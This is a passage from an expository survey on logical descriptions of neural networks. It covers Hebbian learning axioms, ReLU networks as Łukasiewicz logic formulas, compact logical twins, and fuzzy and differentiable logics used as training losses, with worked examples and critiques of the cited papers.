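Leitgeb's nets never change, but *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) added a learning rule. The paper uses ordinary weighted networks of on/off neurons without cycles, which Leitgeb had shown to propagate activity in the same ways as acyclic inhibition nets. Under Hebb's rule, which uses no labels or measure of error, the weight of a connection rises by a fixed amount whenever the neurons at both ends are on.

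Their example again concerns penguins. The network has one input for birds, one for black-and-white animals, and one each for orcas, zebras and pandas. The bird input switches on a hidden neuron, f, which sends 2 to the output "flies". A second hidden neuron, g, receives 3 from each of the orca, zebra and panda inputs and −2 from the black-and-white input, and sends −2 to the same output. A neuron switches on when it receives at least 1.

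At first, a penguin (bird, black-and-white) switches on f but not g, and the network wrongly outputs "flies". An orca gives g an input of 3 − 2 = 1, so g and the black-and-white input are on together and the weight between them rises from −2 to −1. A zebra raises it to 0 and a panda to 1. A penguin now switches on both f and g, so the output receives 2 − 2 = 0 and "flies" stays off. The network still outputs "flies" for an ordinary bird. This result depends a good deal on the choice of weights and animals. A magpie would presumably switch on the same two inputs as a penguin, so the network would now wrongly leave "flies" off.

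Kisby and colleagues list axioms that they believe hold in every such network, and leave open whether the list is complete. One of their two key axioms, "No Surprises", fails in the penguin network. For simple sentences, it requires that B still switches on, after learning, every neuron it switched on before. But "penguin" no longer switches on "flies" after the network learns from the panda. The proof assumes that stronger weights can only spread activity further, which is false when a strengthened connection leads to a neuron that inhibits others.

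Their next paper avoids this mistake. Kisby, Blanco and Moss, in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* (2024), study what happens when the network repeats Hebb's rule on one input until further repetition makes no difference to how activity spreads. For the penguin network, their formula gives 17 repetitions. Write Prop(S) for everything that S eventually switches on, and Reach(S) for everything that can be reached from S along connections, whatever their weights. If the network has learned A in this way, B now switches on

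Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))),

where Prop refers to the network before learning. In other words, learning A has the same effect as adding some neurons to the input B, namely those that A switches on and that lie in or downstream of the overlap between A's activity and B's.

We can check this by letting the original penguin network learn "panda". The activity of "panda" and "penguin" overlaps only in the black-and-white input, and g is the only neuron downstream of that input that "panda" switches on. Learning "panda" therefore amounts to adding g to the input "penguin", which keeps "flies" off. "Bird" and "panda" have no overlap, so birds still fly.

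The equation yields a reduction axiom, a law that rewrites a sentence about the network after learning as one about the network before it:

[A]⟨T⟩B ↔ ⟨T⟩([A]B ∨ (⟨T⟩A ∧ ⟨K⟩(⟨T⟩A ∧ ⟨T⟩[A]B)))

Here [A] means "after learning A", ⟨T⟩ stands for Prop and ⟨K⟩ for Reach. In this paper, "or" is the union of two sets of neurons and "and" is their intersection. On the left, [A] applies to ⟨T⟩B. On the right it applies only to B, one step further in. Four simpler axioms move [A] past the other operators until it stands in front of single letters, where it disappears, because learning does not change which neurons a letter stands for. (The paper prints the axiom for the dual operators T and K, and by its own definitions that version needs "not A" where it has "A". The equation itself is unaffected.)

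If we had a complete set of axioms for Prop and Reach together, adding the reduction axioms would make it complete for learning as well. Kisby and colleagues call this the first completeness theorem for any learning method on neural networks, but it is conditional because nobody had shown that their axioms for Prop and Reach are complete. With such a proof, a designer could build a network that gives a particular answer and provably keeps giving it after training. Kisby and colleagues checked the main theorem and its supporting lemmas in Lean.

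The theorem applies only to on/off neurons, and each neuron must connect to every neuron in every later layer. It describes only the end point of learning, though designers usually want guarantees about the intermediate steps too. Kisby and colleagues left open the extension to backpropagation, which trains practically all networks in use by adjusting graded weights to reduce an error.

### Trained networks as weighted defaults

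Another group starts from networks that backpropagation has already trained. *An ASP Approach for Reasoning on Neural Networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) uses defaults of the form "typical Cs are Ds", each with a weight. In its example, typical birds have wings (+50), have feathers (+50) and fly (+20), while typical penguins are birds (+100), are black (+50) and fly (−70). Reddy is red, has wings and feathers, and flies, so he scores 120 as a bird. Opus has wings and feathers, is black to degree 0.8 and does not fly, so he scores 100. If both count fully as birds, Opus scores 140 as a penguin and Reddy scores 30.

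A multilayer perceptron, a network of successive layers, translates directly into such a knowledge base. Each neuron becomes a concept, and a connection of weight w from neuron j to neuron k becomes "typical Cₖs are Cⱼs", with weight w. An input belongs to a concept to the degree that it activates the corresponding neuron. Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2024), in *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality*, prove that the models of this knowledge base correspond to the network's stationary states. They require each degree of membership to equal the neuron's activation function applied to the weighted sum of its inputs, so the knowledge base is largely the network's own equations in a notation that also lets us ask about typical cases.

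Leitgeb activates the pattern for "bird" and looks at what follows, whereas Alviano and colleagues find the inputs that most strongly activate the output "happiness" and ask what those inputs have in common. Their defaults obey all the laws of system P if the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the degrees of A and B, and if defaults must hold to degree 1. If defaults may hold to a lower degree, Cautious Monotonicity can fail.

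The first trained networks examined had two or three hidden neurons. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* reports tests on the MONK's problems, a set of small benchmark tasks. For one network that had learned its task with 100% accuracy, the ASP solver proved that typical members of the class satisfy the formula the network was meant to learn.

Alviano and colleagues moved on to facial expressions. The inputs were the strengths of 17 facial muscle movements, on a scale from 0 to 5. One network, with hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 neurons, sorted faces into four emotions. They checked defaults about it on a test set of 1,194 images, counting the typical faces that broke each default:

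| Default | Typical faces | Broken at 1/5 | At 2/5 | At 3/5 | At 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces raise the lip corners | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Happy faces raise the lip corners and the cheeks | 255 | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 |
| Surprised faces raise the inner brow, outer brow or upper eyelid | 294 | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 |

The default about lip corners therefore holds to degree 2/5 on these images. Without the word "typical", it does not hold even to degree 1/5. Such checks take time polynomial in the number of images and the length of the formula, but their results apply only to the images in the set.

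Whether the knowledge base entails a default depends on every combination of input levels, and checking it takes much more computation. The problem is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of queries to an NP solver. Alviano and colleagues tried the check on a smaller network, with hidden layers of 50 and 25 neurons, that only separated happy faces from others. The network translates into 2,201 weighted defaults, and its inputs have about 17 trillion combinations.

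The researchers asked whether typical happy faces raise the cheeks or the lip corners. On the test set this default held to degree 3/5, but the solver found a counterexample at that degree and could confirm only 1/5. For a weaker default, with two more muscle movements as alternatives, the solver proved degree 1/5 in minutes and refuted 4/5 in seconds, but had no answer for 2/5 or 3/5 after hours. Some of the combinations of muscle movements it searches may never occur on a real face. When the researchers required three movements that they assumed incompatible with happiness to stay at 0, the solver proved the first default to degree 2/5 and the weaker one to 3/5, again after hours. A network with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons was about as accurate, and the same checks on it took seconds.

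These proofs apply to a copy of the network that rounds every neuron's activation to the nearest fifth. Alviano and colleagues prove that the discrepancy between the copy and the original approaches zero as the number of rounding levels grows. But with any fixed number of levels, the copy can have stationary states that the original lacks, and can miss some that it has. A default proved with five levels may therefore fail in the original network.

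## ReLU networks as formulas of Łukasiewicz logic

The proofs about facial expressions apply to a copy of the network that rounds every activation. Łukasiewicz logic can describe ReLU networks without rounding. If a network's inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, the network computes the truth function of a formula, which is the function from the values of the formula's letters to its truth value. The logic goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz, who studied truth values between true and false in the 1920s.

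### Neurons as connectives

Łukasiewicz logic has three basic connectives:

| In words | In symbols | Value |
|---|---|---|
| not x | ¬x | 1 − x |
| x or y | x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) |
| x and y | x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) |

If every value is 0 or 1, these connectives are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". But two sentences of value 0.5 have the value 1 when joined by "or" and 0 when joined by "and". Repeating a sentence can also change the value, since x ⊕ x is min(1, 2x) rather than x, and this lets a formula express a weight of 2.

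Below, ρ(t) = max(0, t) is the ReLU function, and clip(t) = max(0, min(1, t)) also caps values at 1. A clipped neuron with two weights of 1 and no bias computes clip(x + y), which is "x or y". With a bias of −1, it computes clip(x + y − 1), which is "x and y". A negative weight becomes a negation, so ρ(x − y), which equals max(0, x + (1 − y) − 1), is "x and not y".

For example, a network could have two hidden neurons, ρ(x − y) and ρ(y), and an output neuron that adds their outputs and clips the sum. Replacing each neuron with its connective gives the formula (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y.

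| x | y | ρ(x − y) | Network's output | ¬y | x ⊙ ¬y | Formula's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The network and the formula both compute the larger of x and y. They agree at every point because each neuron computes the function that defines its connective.

### Which networks have formulas

McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] is the truth function of a Łukasiewicz formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) shows that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases, and outputs in [0,1], compute exactly these functions, so every such network is equivalent to some formula and every formula to some such network.

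Training rarely produces integer weights, and no Łukasiewicz formula has even the value x/2. Logicians had already extended the logic to cover such functions:

| Weights and biases | Operation added to the logic | Name |
|---|---|---|
| integers | none | Łukasiewicz logic |
| fractions | dividing a truth value by a whole number | Rational Łukasiewicz logic |
| real numbers | multiplying a truth value by a number from 0 to 1 | Riesz Łukasiewicz logic |

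In the last of these logics, a neuron that computes clip(x/√2 − 2y) becomes "x, scaled by 1/√2, and not (y or y)". Computers store every weight as a rational number, so Rational Łukasiewicz logic is enough to express any stored network, though it does not describe the rounding when the network runs.

These results restrict the inputs and outputs to values between 0 and 1. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) allow any real numbers as inputs, activations and outputs, and require only that the weights and biases be rational. They choose a bound k, map the interval [−k, k] linearly onto [0, 1], and match networks with formulas of Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every rational number between 0 and 1. The formula gives a scaled version of the network's output.

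Heiman and colleagues argue that plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot do the same. This seems to be because the scaling turns 0 into 1/2, so even a network that always outputs 0 needs a formula whose value is always 1/2. By McNaughton's theorem, no such formula exists, because 1/2 is not an integer.

### Extracting the formula

The algorithm of Zhang and Bölcskei can be tried on the small network from the introduction, the one whose output spikes at x = 0.334. Its biases are fractions, but 1000 × ρ(x − 0.333) is the same as ρ(1000x − 333), so the network can be rewritten with integers:

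y = ρ(1000x − 333) − 2ρ(1000x − 334) + ρ(1000x − 335)

The algorithm first replaces ReLU neurons with clipped ones, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A neuron whose input t never exceeds B becomes the sum clip(t) + clip(t − 1) + clip(t − 2) + …, which has B terms when B is a positive whole number. The three neurons here have maximum inputs of 667, 666 and 665, so they become 1,998 clipped neurons. Many of these are identical, and merging them cancels everything except clip(1000x − 333) − clip(1000x − 334).

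Next, the algorithm turns each clipped neuron into a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time. If f is the neuron's weighted sum and x has a weight of at least 1, then

clip(f) = (clip(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(f − x + 1).

For clip(2x − 1), the term clip(x − 1) is always 0 and clip(x) is x, so the result is x ⊙ x. The identity clip(f) = ¬clip(1 − f) handles neurons whose leading weight is negative.

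Finally, the algorithm substitutes the formulas into one another, layer by layer. Let A be the formula for clip(1000x − 333) and B the formula for clip(1000x − 334). The output neuron subtracts the value of B from the value of A, so the formula for the whole network is A ⊙ ¬B. The value of A rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0.333 to 0.334, and the value of B does the same as x goes from 0.334 to 0.335. The formula amounts to "x has passed 0.333 and has not passed 0.334", which shows the spike that 101 tests missed.

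This works only because A and B are abbreviations. If we write A out in terms of x, removing one unit of weight at a time, it has more than 10²⁷⁵ letters. In general, the formula for one neuron can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 letters, where m is the sum of the sizes of its weights. Zhang and Bölcskei mention an older procedure whose formulas grow only with the square of the weight, but the formula here would still have something like a million letters.

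The length of the extracted formula also depends on the network's architecture. The tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, has the four-letter formula (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x). Applying it s times in a row gives a zigzag of 2ˢ straight pieces. The algorithm extracts a formula with 4ˢ letters from a deep network that repeats the tent s times. If a network with one hidden layer computes the same zigzag, the length of the extracted formula grows like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹.

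Zhang and Bölcskei also built deep networks from random formulas of 4 to 14 letters, 500 for each length, and their algorithm recovered formulas of almost exactly the original lengths. This test favors the algorithm because each network was built from the connectives of a short formula. It doesn't establish whether a trained network contains a similarly short formula.

### When two networks are the same

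Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Earlier work showed that, in networks with the smooth activation function tanh, rearrangements within a single layer account for all such cases. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) determines which changes account for them in ReLU networks.

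They introduce the problem with two networks, ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) and ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1). Both output 0 when x < 0, x when 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 1 when x > 1. The first has two hidden layers and the second has one, so no rearrangement within layers can turn one into the other.

This pair is almost trivial on the unit interval, where the logic applies, because both networks return x there. The formula for the two-layer network is ¬¬x, which reduces to x by double negation. In the other network, ρ(x − 1) is 0 throughout the interval, so that neuron adds nothing to the output.

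The theorem excludes idle parts like this by requiring networks to be non-degenerate, which means that every hidden neuron is active for some inputs and inactive for others, has at least one nonzero outgoing weight, and does not duplicate another neuron in its layer. Two such networks with integer weights and outputs in [0,1] compute the same function on the unit cube if and only if one network's formula can be turned into the other's in finitely many steps using the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic.

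Most of these axioms are familiar from ordinary logic: the order and grouping of "or" do not matter, "x and not x" is 0, and so on. A less familiar one is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x.

The left side of the axiom is the formula above for the larger of x and y, and the right side is the same formula with x and y swapped. They correspond to two networks, one containing ρ(x − y) and the other ρ(y − x). Zhang and Bölcskei class this axiom as a deep symmetry because it nests one neuron inside another and the inner neuron outputs zero for some inputs. Applying it means merging the hidden layer into the output, rewriting the result and splitting it again. Between the merge and the split, a single unit computes the larger of two numbers. No single clipped neuron can do this, so the intermediate formulas are not networks of the usual kind.

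Chang proved in the 1950s that the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic are complete, meaning that whenever two formulas have the same truth function, finitely many applications of the axioms lead from one to the other. In classical logic, a formula with n letters has a truth table of 2ⁿ rows. Two formulas with the same table can both be rewritten as a list of the rows where they are true, so each can be turned into the other. This argument fails for Łukasiewicz logic because truth values range from 0 to 1 and the table would have infinitely many rows.

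Extraction preserves the function, so two networks that compute the same function yield formulas with the same truth function. By Chang's theorem, the axioms can then transform one formula into the other. Conversely, applying an axiom never changes a truth value, so networks whose formulas can be transformed into each other this way compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei also keep the formulas arranged in layers, so they can recover a non-degenerate network, including its weights, from its formulas.

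The result extends to fractional and real weights, with extra axioms for division and multiplication. With real weights, the inputs can come from any box, because rescaling maps the box to the unit cube.

Rewriting the formula can also simplify the network. One of their examples is (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)). Regrouping the second part puts x next to ¬x, which makes that part 0 and leaves x ⊙ y. The branch of the network for the second part is therefore unnecessary, and a single neuron can compute the result.

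The theorem guarantees that a sequence of rewrites exists but gives no efficient way to find one. A fixed set of rules brings every classical formula to a standard form, but nobody knows of such a set for Łukasiewicz formulas. One can list every derivation from the first formula until the second appears, but if the two networks compute different functions, the search never ends.

### A twin of manageable size

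A solver cannot use a formula with 10²⁷⁵ letters. In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) describe how to keep the logical description of a network small. They call such a description a logical twin of the network.

They compare their construction with two earlier ones. Their own previous method divided the input space into regions on which the network is linear. Each hidden neuron can be on or off, so a network with 35 of them has about 34 billion combinations to consider. Zhang and Bölcskei's method splits a neuron into more copies as its maximum output grows. A maximum of a million takes seven digits to write but leads to about a million neurons, so the enlarged network can be exponentially bigger than the description of the original.

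Preto and Finger avoid the splitting by normalising. If a neuron's maximum output M is more than 1, they divide its weights and bias by M and multiply its outgoing weights by M. In their example, a neuron that computes ρ(4/3·x₁ − x₂) has a maximum of 4/3. It becomes clip(x₁ − 3/4·x₂), and the next layer multiplies its output by 4/3. The network still computes the same function with the same number of neurons.

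They also give each neuron a new letter H and add a linking formula, H ↔ φ, where φ is the neuron's own formula. In Łukasiewicz logic, H ↔ φ has the value 1 exactly when H and φ have the same value. Later neurons can then refer to H, whereas substitution would copy φ into every neuron that it feeds, and do so again at every layer.

The twin therefore consists of a letter for the output and a knowledge base of side conditions. If a model of the knowledge base assigns the network's input values to the input letters, it also assigns the network's output value to the output letter. Such a model exists for every possible input.

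Side conditions can also express what single formulas cannot. The formula Z ↔ ¬Z, a contradiction in classical logic, is fully true here when Z has the value 1/2. Similarly, Z ↔ ¬(Z ⊕ Z) fixes Z at 1/3. Plain Łukasiewicz logic can therefore handle fractional weights without a division operation. Large weights also need few new letters. A weight of 1000 takes ten, in a chain where each letter has double the value of the one before. Preto and Finger prove that the twin's size and the time needed to write it are polynomial in the length of the network's description.

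They tested all three methods on 700 random networks with five hidden layers and up to seven neurons per layer. The method based on regions was the slowest, and for three networks its regions lacked a property the method needs to be correct. Splitting neurons was much faster but gave larger twins. The new method was faster than splitting and gave smaller twins. They then ran only the new method on networks with ten hidden layers. At the largest size, 50 neurons per layer, it took less than five seconds on average.

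These networks had random weights, and the times cover only writing the twin, not proving anything about the network. The theorem also assumes exact fractions, but the program normalises the weights in floating-point arithmetic and then approximates them by fractions whose numerators and denominators stay below a fixed limit. The twin may therefore describe a slightly different network, and a property proved of it might not hold for the original.

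### What an exact formula is good for

A twin turns a question about a network, such as whether the small network's output can exceed 0.5, into a question about models. In earlier papers, Preto and Finger expressed two standard properties this way, reachability (which outputs a network can produce) and robustness (small changes to an input do not change the answer). To check whether two networks are equivalent, one can give their twins the same input letters and test whether the output letters agree in every model.

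Deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula can have the value 1 is NP-complete, and deciding whether it always does is coNP-complete, so questions about a network may still be hard to answer even when its equivalent formula is short. Albarghouthi's translation is also exact and compact, so Łukasiewicz logic does not extend the range of properties that can be checked. Its advantage is its axioms, which fully characterize when two networks compute the same function and allow formulas to be simplified algebraically.

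Łukasiewicz formulas also don't explain what the hidden neurons represent in human terms. The formula isn't unique, since it depends on the architecture and on which variable the algorithm removes first. Preto and Finger concede that large formulas may be no easier for people to understand than the network.

One remedy is to train the network to have a short formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1 during training, so that many neurons each correspond to a single connective. On one of the MONK's problems, where the task is to learn a rule for classifying cartoon robots, this produced the formula ¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour), with 97.2% accuracy.

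The formula is readable, but its words come from the dataset, whose inputs already had names. It also leaves out an exception that the rule behind the data makes for some robots that hold a sword.

When no single connective matches a neuron, Leandro breaks the neuron into a tree of two-input neurons, using the closest tree if none matches exactly. Łukasiewicz logic does not require this approximation. For example, the neuron clip(x + y + z − 1) is neither a plain "and" nor "or", but it has the exact formula ((y ⊙ z) ⊕ x) ⊙ (y ⊕ z). The exact formula has to repeat variables, and with larger weights the repetition soon makes it unreadable.

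## Degrees of truth as a training target

Designers of differentiable logics start from a formula and train a network to satisfy it, whereas Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm starts from a finished network and finds its formula.

Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A sentence that is simply true or false cannot guide this process, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes its truth value. Relaxing the logic solves this by allowing degrees of truth, so a sentence can be 0.70 true before a training step and 0.71 after.

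The method places no conditions on the network's architecture, and it can add knowledge that is missing from the data. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use the example of a network that reads the visible faces of a die from a photograph. The labels don't include the rule that opposite faces cannot both be visible, but a designer can write this rule as a logical sentence and add its degree of falsehood to the loss.

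### One rule in three logics

Most fuzzy logics define "and" with a t-norm, a function that combines two truth values x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one. The order and grouping of the values must not matter, the result must never fall when either value rises, and combining a value with 1 (fully true) must leave it unchanged. The three standard t-norms are the minimum (Gödel logic), the product (product logic) and max(0, x + y − 1) (Łukasiewicz logic).

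Each t-norm has a matching implication, which determines the truth value of "if A then B" from the values a of A and b of B. The implication has the value 1 when a ≤ b. Otherwise, its value is b in Gödel logic, b/a in product logic and 1 − a + b in Łukasiewicz logic.

Take the rule "if it has wings and feathers, it is a bird", and suppose a network gives an animal 0.8 for wings, 0.6 for feathers and 0.3 for bird. The last three columns show the gradient, which is how fast the rule's value rises as each input rises.

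| Logic | Wings and feathers | Whole rule | Wings | Feathers | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0.48 | 0.625 | −0.78 | −1.04 | 2.08 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The same three outputs make the rule mostly false in one logic and nearly true in another. In Gödel logic, only "bird" receives a gradient. In the other two, training raises "bird" but also lowers "wings" and "feathers", so the network can learn to satisfy the rule by no longer recognising feathers. In Łukasiewicz logic, the gradient can also vanish entirely. If "wings" and "feathers" have the values 0.5 and 0.4, their conjunction is 0, so the rule is fully true whatever the value of "bird", and none of the three outputs receives a gradient.

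Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, extend this approach to first-order sentences. Each object becomes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, and each predicate becomes a network that takes such a list and returns a truth value. Quantifiers become a kind of average over the objects in the data. Later versions compute "for all" as

1 − (mean of (1 − v)ᵖ)^(1/p),

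where v is the value of the sentence for each object and p is a number that the designer chooses. If a rule is fully true of nine animals and fully false of a tenth, "for all" has the value 0.9 when p is 1 and about 0.68 when p is 2. It approaches 0, the classical answer, only as p grows without limit. "There exists" is (mean of vᵖ)^(1/p). The loss is 1 minus the combined value of all the sentences, so training raises the fidelity directly.

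### Intervals and probabilities

A single truth value cannot distinguish a half-true sentence from one about which nothing is known. Logical Neural Networks, which Riegel and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2020, therefore store a lower and an upper bound on the truth value of every sentence. An unknown sentence has the bounds 0 and 1. Each neuron corresponds to part of a formula, and the network tightens the bounds by working from the parts to the whole and back.

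Suppose that in Łukasiewicz logic, "it has feathers" has a truth value a of at least 0.8, and "if it has feathers, it is a bird" has a truth value of at least 0.9. If b is the truth value of "it is a bird", then 1 − a + b is at least 0.9, so b is at least 0.7. This lower bound can fall further with each such inference. If other evidence puts b at 0.2 or below, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which is a contradiction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such contradictions.

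Probabilistic losses also produce numbers between 0 and 1. A fuzzy logic computes the value of a sentence from the values of its parts, whereas semantic loss, a probabilistic loss, adds up the probabilities of all the interpretations that make the sentence true.

Probability and degree of truth differ even for "A or not A". If A has probability 0.6, the sentence has probability 1. In product logic, "or" is x + y − xy, and if "not" is 1 − x, a value of 0.6 for A gives the sentence the value 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76. Training would then push A towards 1, although the sentence is true in every interpretation and so gives no reason to change A. The probabilistic loss avoids this mistake, but n letters have 2ⁿ interpretations, and no known method sums their probabilities quickly for every sentence, whereas a fuzzy value can be computed in one pass through the formula.

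### A true "or" with two false parts

A designer who trains a network until a sentence reaches the value for "true" wants to conclude that the sentence is true in the ordinary sense. Papers on differentiable logic often call this guarantee soundness, but the word already has two other uses in this field. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) calls it adequacy relative to Boolean logic.

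Łukasiewicz logic is not adequate, because an "or" of two disjuncts with value 0.5 is fully true though neither disjunct is true. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni et al., 2024) defines the value of x ≤ y in its fuzzy logics as 1 − (x − y)/(x + y) for positive x > y. "3 ≤ 1" and "6 ≤ 2" therefore both have the value 0.5, and "3 ≤ 1 or 6 ≤ 2" is fully true in Łukasiewicz logic.

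Researchers have also designed logics specifically for learning, with other scales. DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) gives each sentence a loss that measures how much it is violated. The sentence x ≤ y has loss max(x − y, 0), "and" adds the losses of its parts, "or" multiplies them, and a sentence is true when its loss is exactly 0.

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how a system should behave over time and measures the margin by which a sentence holds or fails. The sentence x ≤ y has the value y − x, and a sentence counts as true when its value is at least 0. Traditionally, the value of an "and" sentence in STL is the minimum of its conjuncts' values. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) replaces the minimum with a weighted average that weights the lowest conjunct most heavily.

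Negation causes trouble in both DL2 and STL. DL2 defines negation only for comparisons, and rewrites longer formulas until every negation applies to a single comparison. In STL, negation reverses the sign of a formula's value. "3 = 3" has the value 0, which counts as true, so its negation also has the value 0 and counts as true.

Affeldt and colleagues compared these logics in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof-checking language like Lean. In the table, "idempotent" means that "A and A" has the same value as A, and "shadow-lifting" means roughly that improving any one conjunct improves the whole conjunction.

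| Logic | "And" | Adequate | Smooth "and" | Shadow-lifting | Idempotent | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Product | xy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | x + y | without "not" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| STL | weighted average | without "not" | weakly | yes | yes | no |

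The adequacy results come from the 2024 paper. The 2026 version leaves adequacy and smoothness to future work. The smoothness entries above follow from the formulas and, for STL, from Varnai and Dimarogonas. The newer version mostly adds results about inference. Affeldt and colleagues give DL2 its first set of inference rules and prove them sound. They doubt that the usual kind of rules exists for STL, because the grouping of its conjuncts affects the result.

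Formalisation also exposed errors. In an earlier pen-and-paper study, some of the same researchers had tried to prove Yager logic adequate by analogy with other fuzzy logics, but it generalises Łukasiewicz logic and fails in the same way. The study also contained mistakes in scaling comparisons to the interval from 0 to 1. The original proof that STL is shadow-lifting covered only one of two cases. The other needed a separate argument using L'Hôpital's rule, which the researchers first had to add to Rocq's library.

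### Why no "and" has every virtue

When the value of a conjunction is the minimum of its conjuncts' values, only the lowest conjunct affects it. If two conjuncts both have the value 0.3, raising one of them to 0.4 leaves the conjunction at 0.3, and the learner receives no reward for its progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this shadowing. Their shadow-lifting property requires that when all conjuncts have the same nonzero value, the partial derivative of the conjunction's value with respect to each conjunct is positive.

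They also observed that no "and" can be shadow-lifting, idempotent and associative at once. An idempotent and associative "and" would reduce both (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1) to the conjunction of (1, 1.1), although the second set is better. There is a short proof using derivatives. Let f(x, y) be a differentiable "and", and let p and q be its partial derivatives with respect to x and y at a point (a, a).

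1. Idempotence means that f(a, a) = a for every a. When both inputs rise together, the output rises at the same rate, so p + q = 1.
2. Associativity gives f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b), and by idempotence the right side is f(a, b).
3. Now differentiate f(a, f(a, b)) = f(a, b) with respect to b, at b = a. On the left, the inner function contributes a factor q and the outer function another. The right side gives q. Hence q² = q.
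4. So q is 0 or 1. If q is 1, then p is 0 by step 1. Either way, one conjunct receives no gradient.

Every logic in the table therefore lacks at least one of the three properties. Product logic and DL2 lack idempotence, so in DL2 a designer who writes the same rule twice doubles its loss. STL's "and" is not associative, and its value can fall when a conjunct improves. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that this must sometimes happen for any "and" with all the properties they want. With the setting they use in their simulations, raising the second of two conjuncts from −0.5 to 1 while the first stays at −1 lowers the result from about −0.93 to about −0.998. Their definition of shadow-lifting allows this because it concerns only conjuncts of equal value. Flinkow and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring the result to rise whenever any conjunct rises, yet they too list STL as shadow-lifting.

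Smoothness conflicts with adequacy in a similar way. Suppose an "and" on the STL scale is idempotent and has the right sign. If one conjunct is 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because it changes sign whenever the zero conjunct does. The function is therefore 0 along both positive axes, so both partial derivatives at (0, 0) are 0. If the function were smooth, it would stay at 0, to a first approximation, when both conjuncts rise to a small number ε, but idempotence requires the value ε. Varnai and Dimarogonas settle for weak smoothness, which lets the gradient jump where two conjuncts tie for lowest.

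Their experiment suggests that shadow-lifting speeds up learning but can make it less reliable. A simulated robot had to keep returning to two regions at least once every four seconds. With the new "and", it learned to satisfy the task 20–25% faster than with the minimum. Without initial guidance, however, the learning algorithm found a feasible solution in only 60% of 25 runs with the new "and", compared with 84% with the minimum.

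Flinkow and colleagues propose Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which gives up exact idempotence but stays close to it. Lower values mean a sentence is truer, and a sentence counts as true at 0 or below. "And" is (1/p) log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), a smooth version of the maximum, and "or" is −(1/p) log(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ), a smooth version of the minimum. Both are associative, and both pass some gradient to every part of a sentence. "A and A" differs from A by (log 2)/p, which is about 0.14 at p = 5, the setting in their experiments.

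The proof that a sentence has a value of at most 0 exactly when it is true holds only in the limit where p is infinite and smoothness is lost. At p = 5, an "or" of two slightly false sentences, each with value 0.1, has a value of about −0.04 and so counts as true. Łukasiewicz logic fails in the same way, but on a larger scale.

### Training first, verifying afterwards

Defenders of these methods can reply that a training signal only has to lead to good weights, not be a sound logic, and that a verifier can then check the finished network against the original sentence, read in the ordinary way. Flinkow and colleagues follow this pattern, known as continuous verification. They train a network with a sentence, try to prove the same sentence about the network, and train it again if the proof fails.

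Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, add that DL2's kind of adequacy is of little use. It applies only when the loss is exactly 0, which never happens in practice, and it does not explain why lowering the loss should help. They propose a logic in which proofs have degrees, and prove that the loss of a propositional specification measures the degree to which the specification holds. This gives the loss a logical meaning, but a designer who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to run a verifier.

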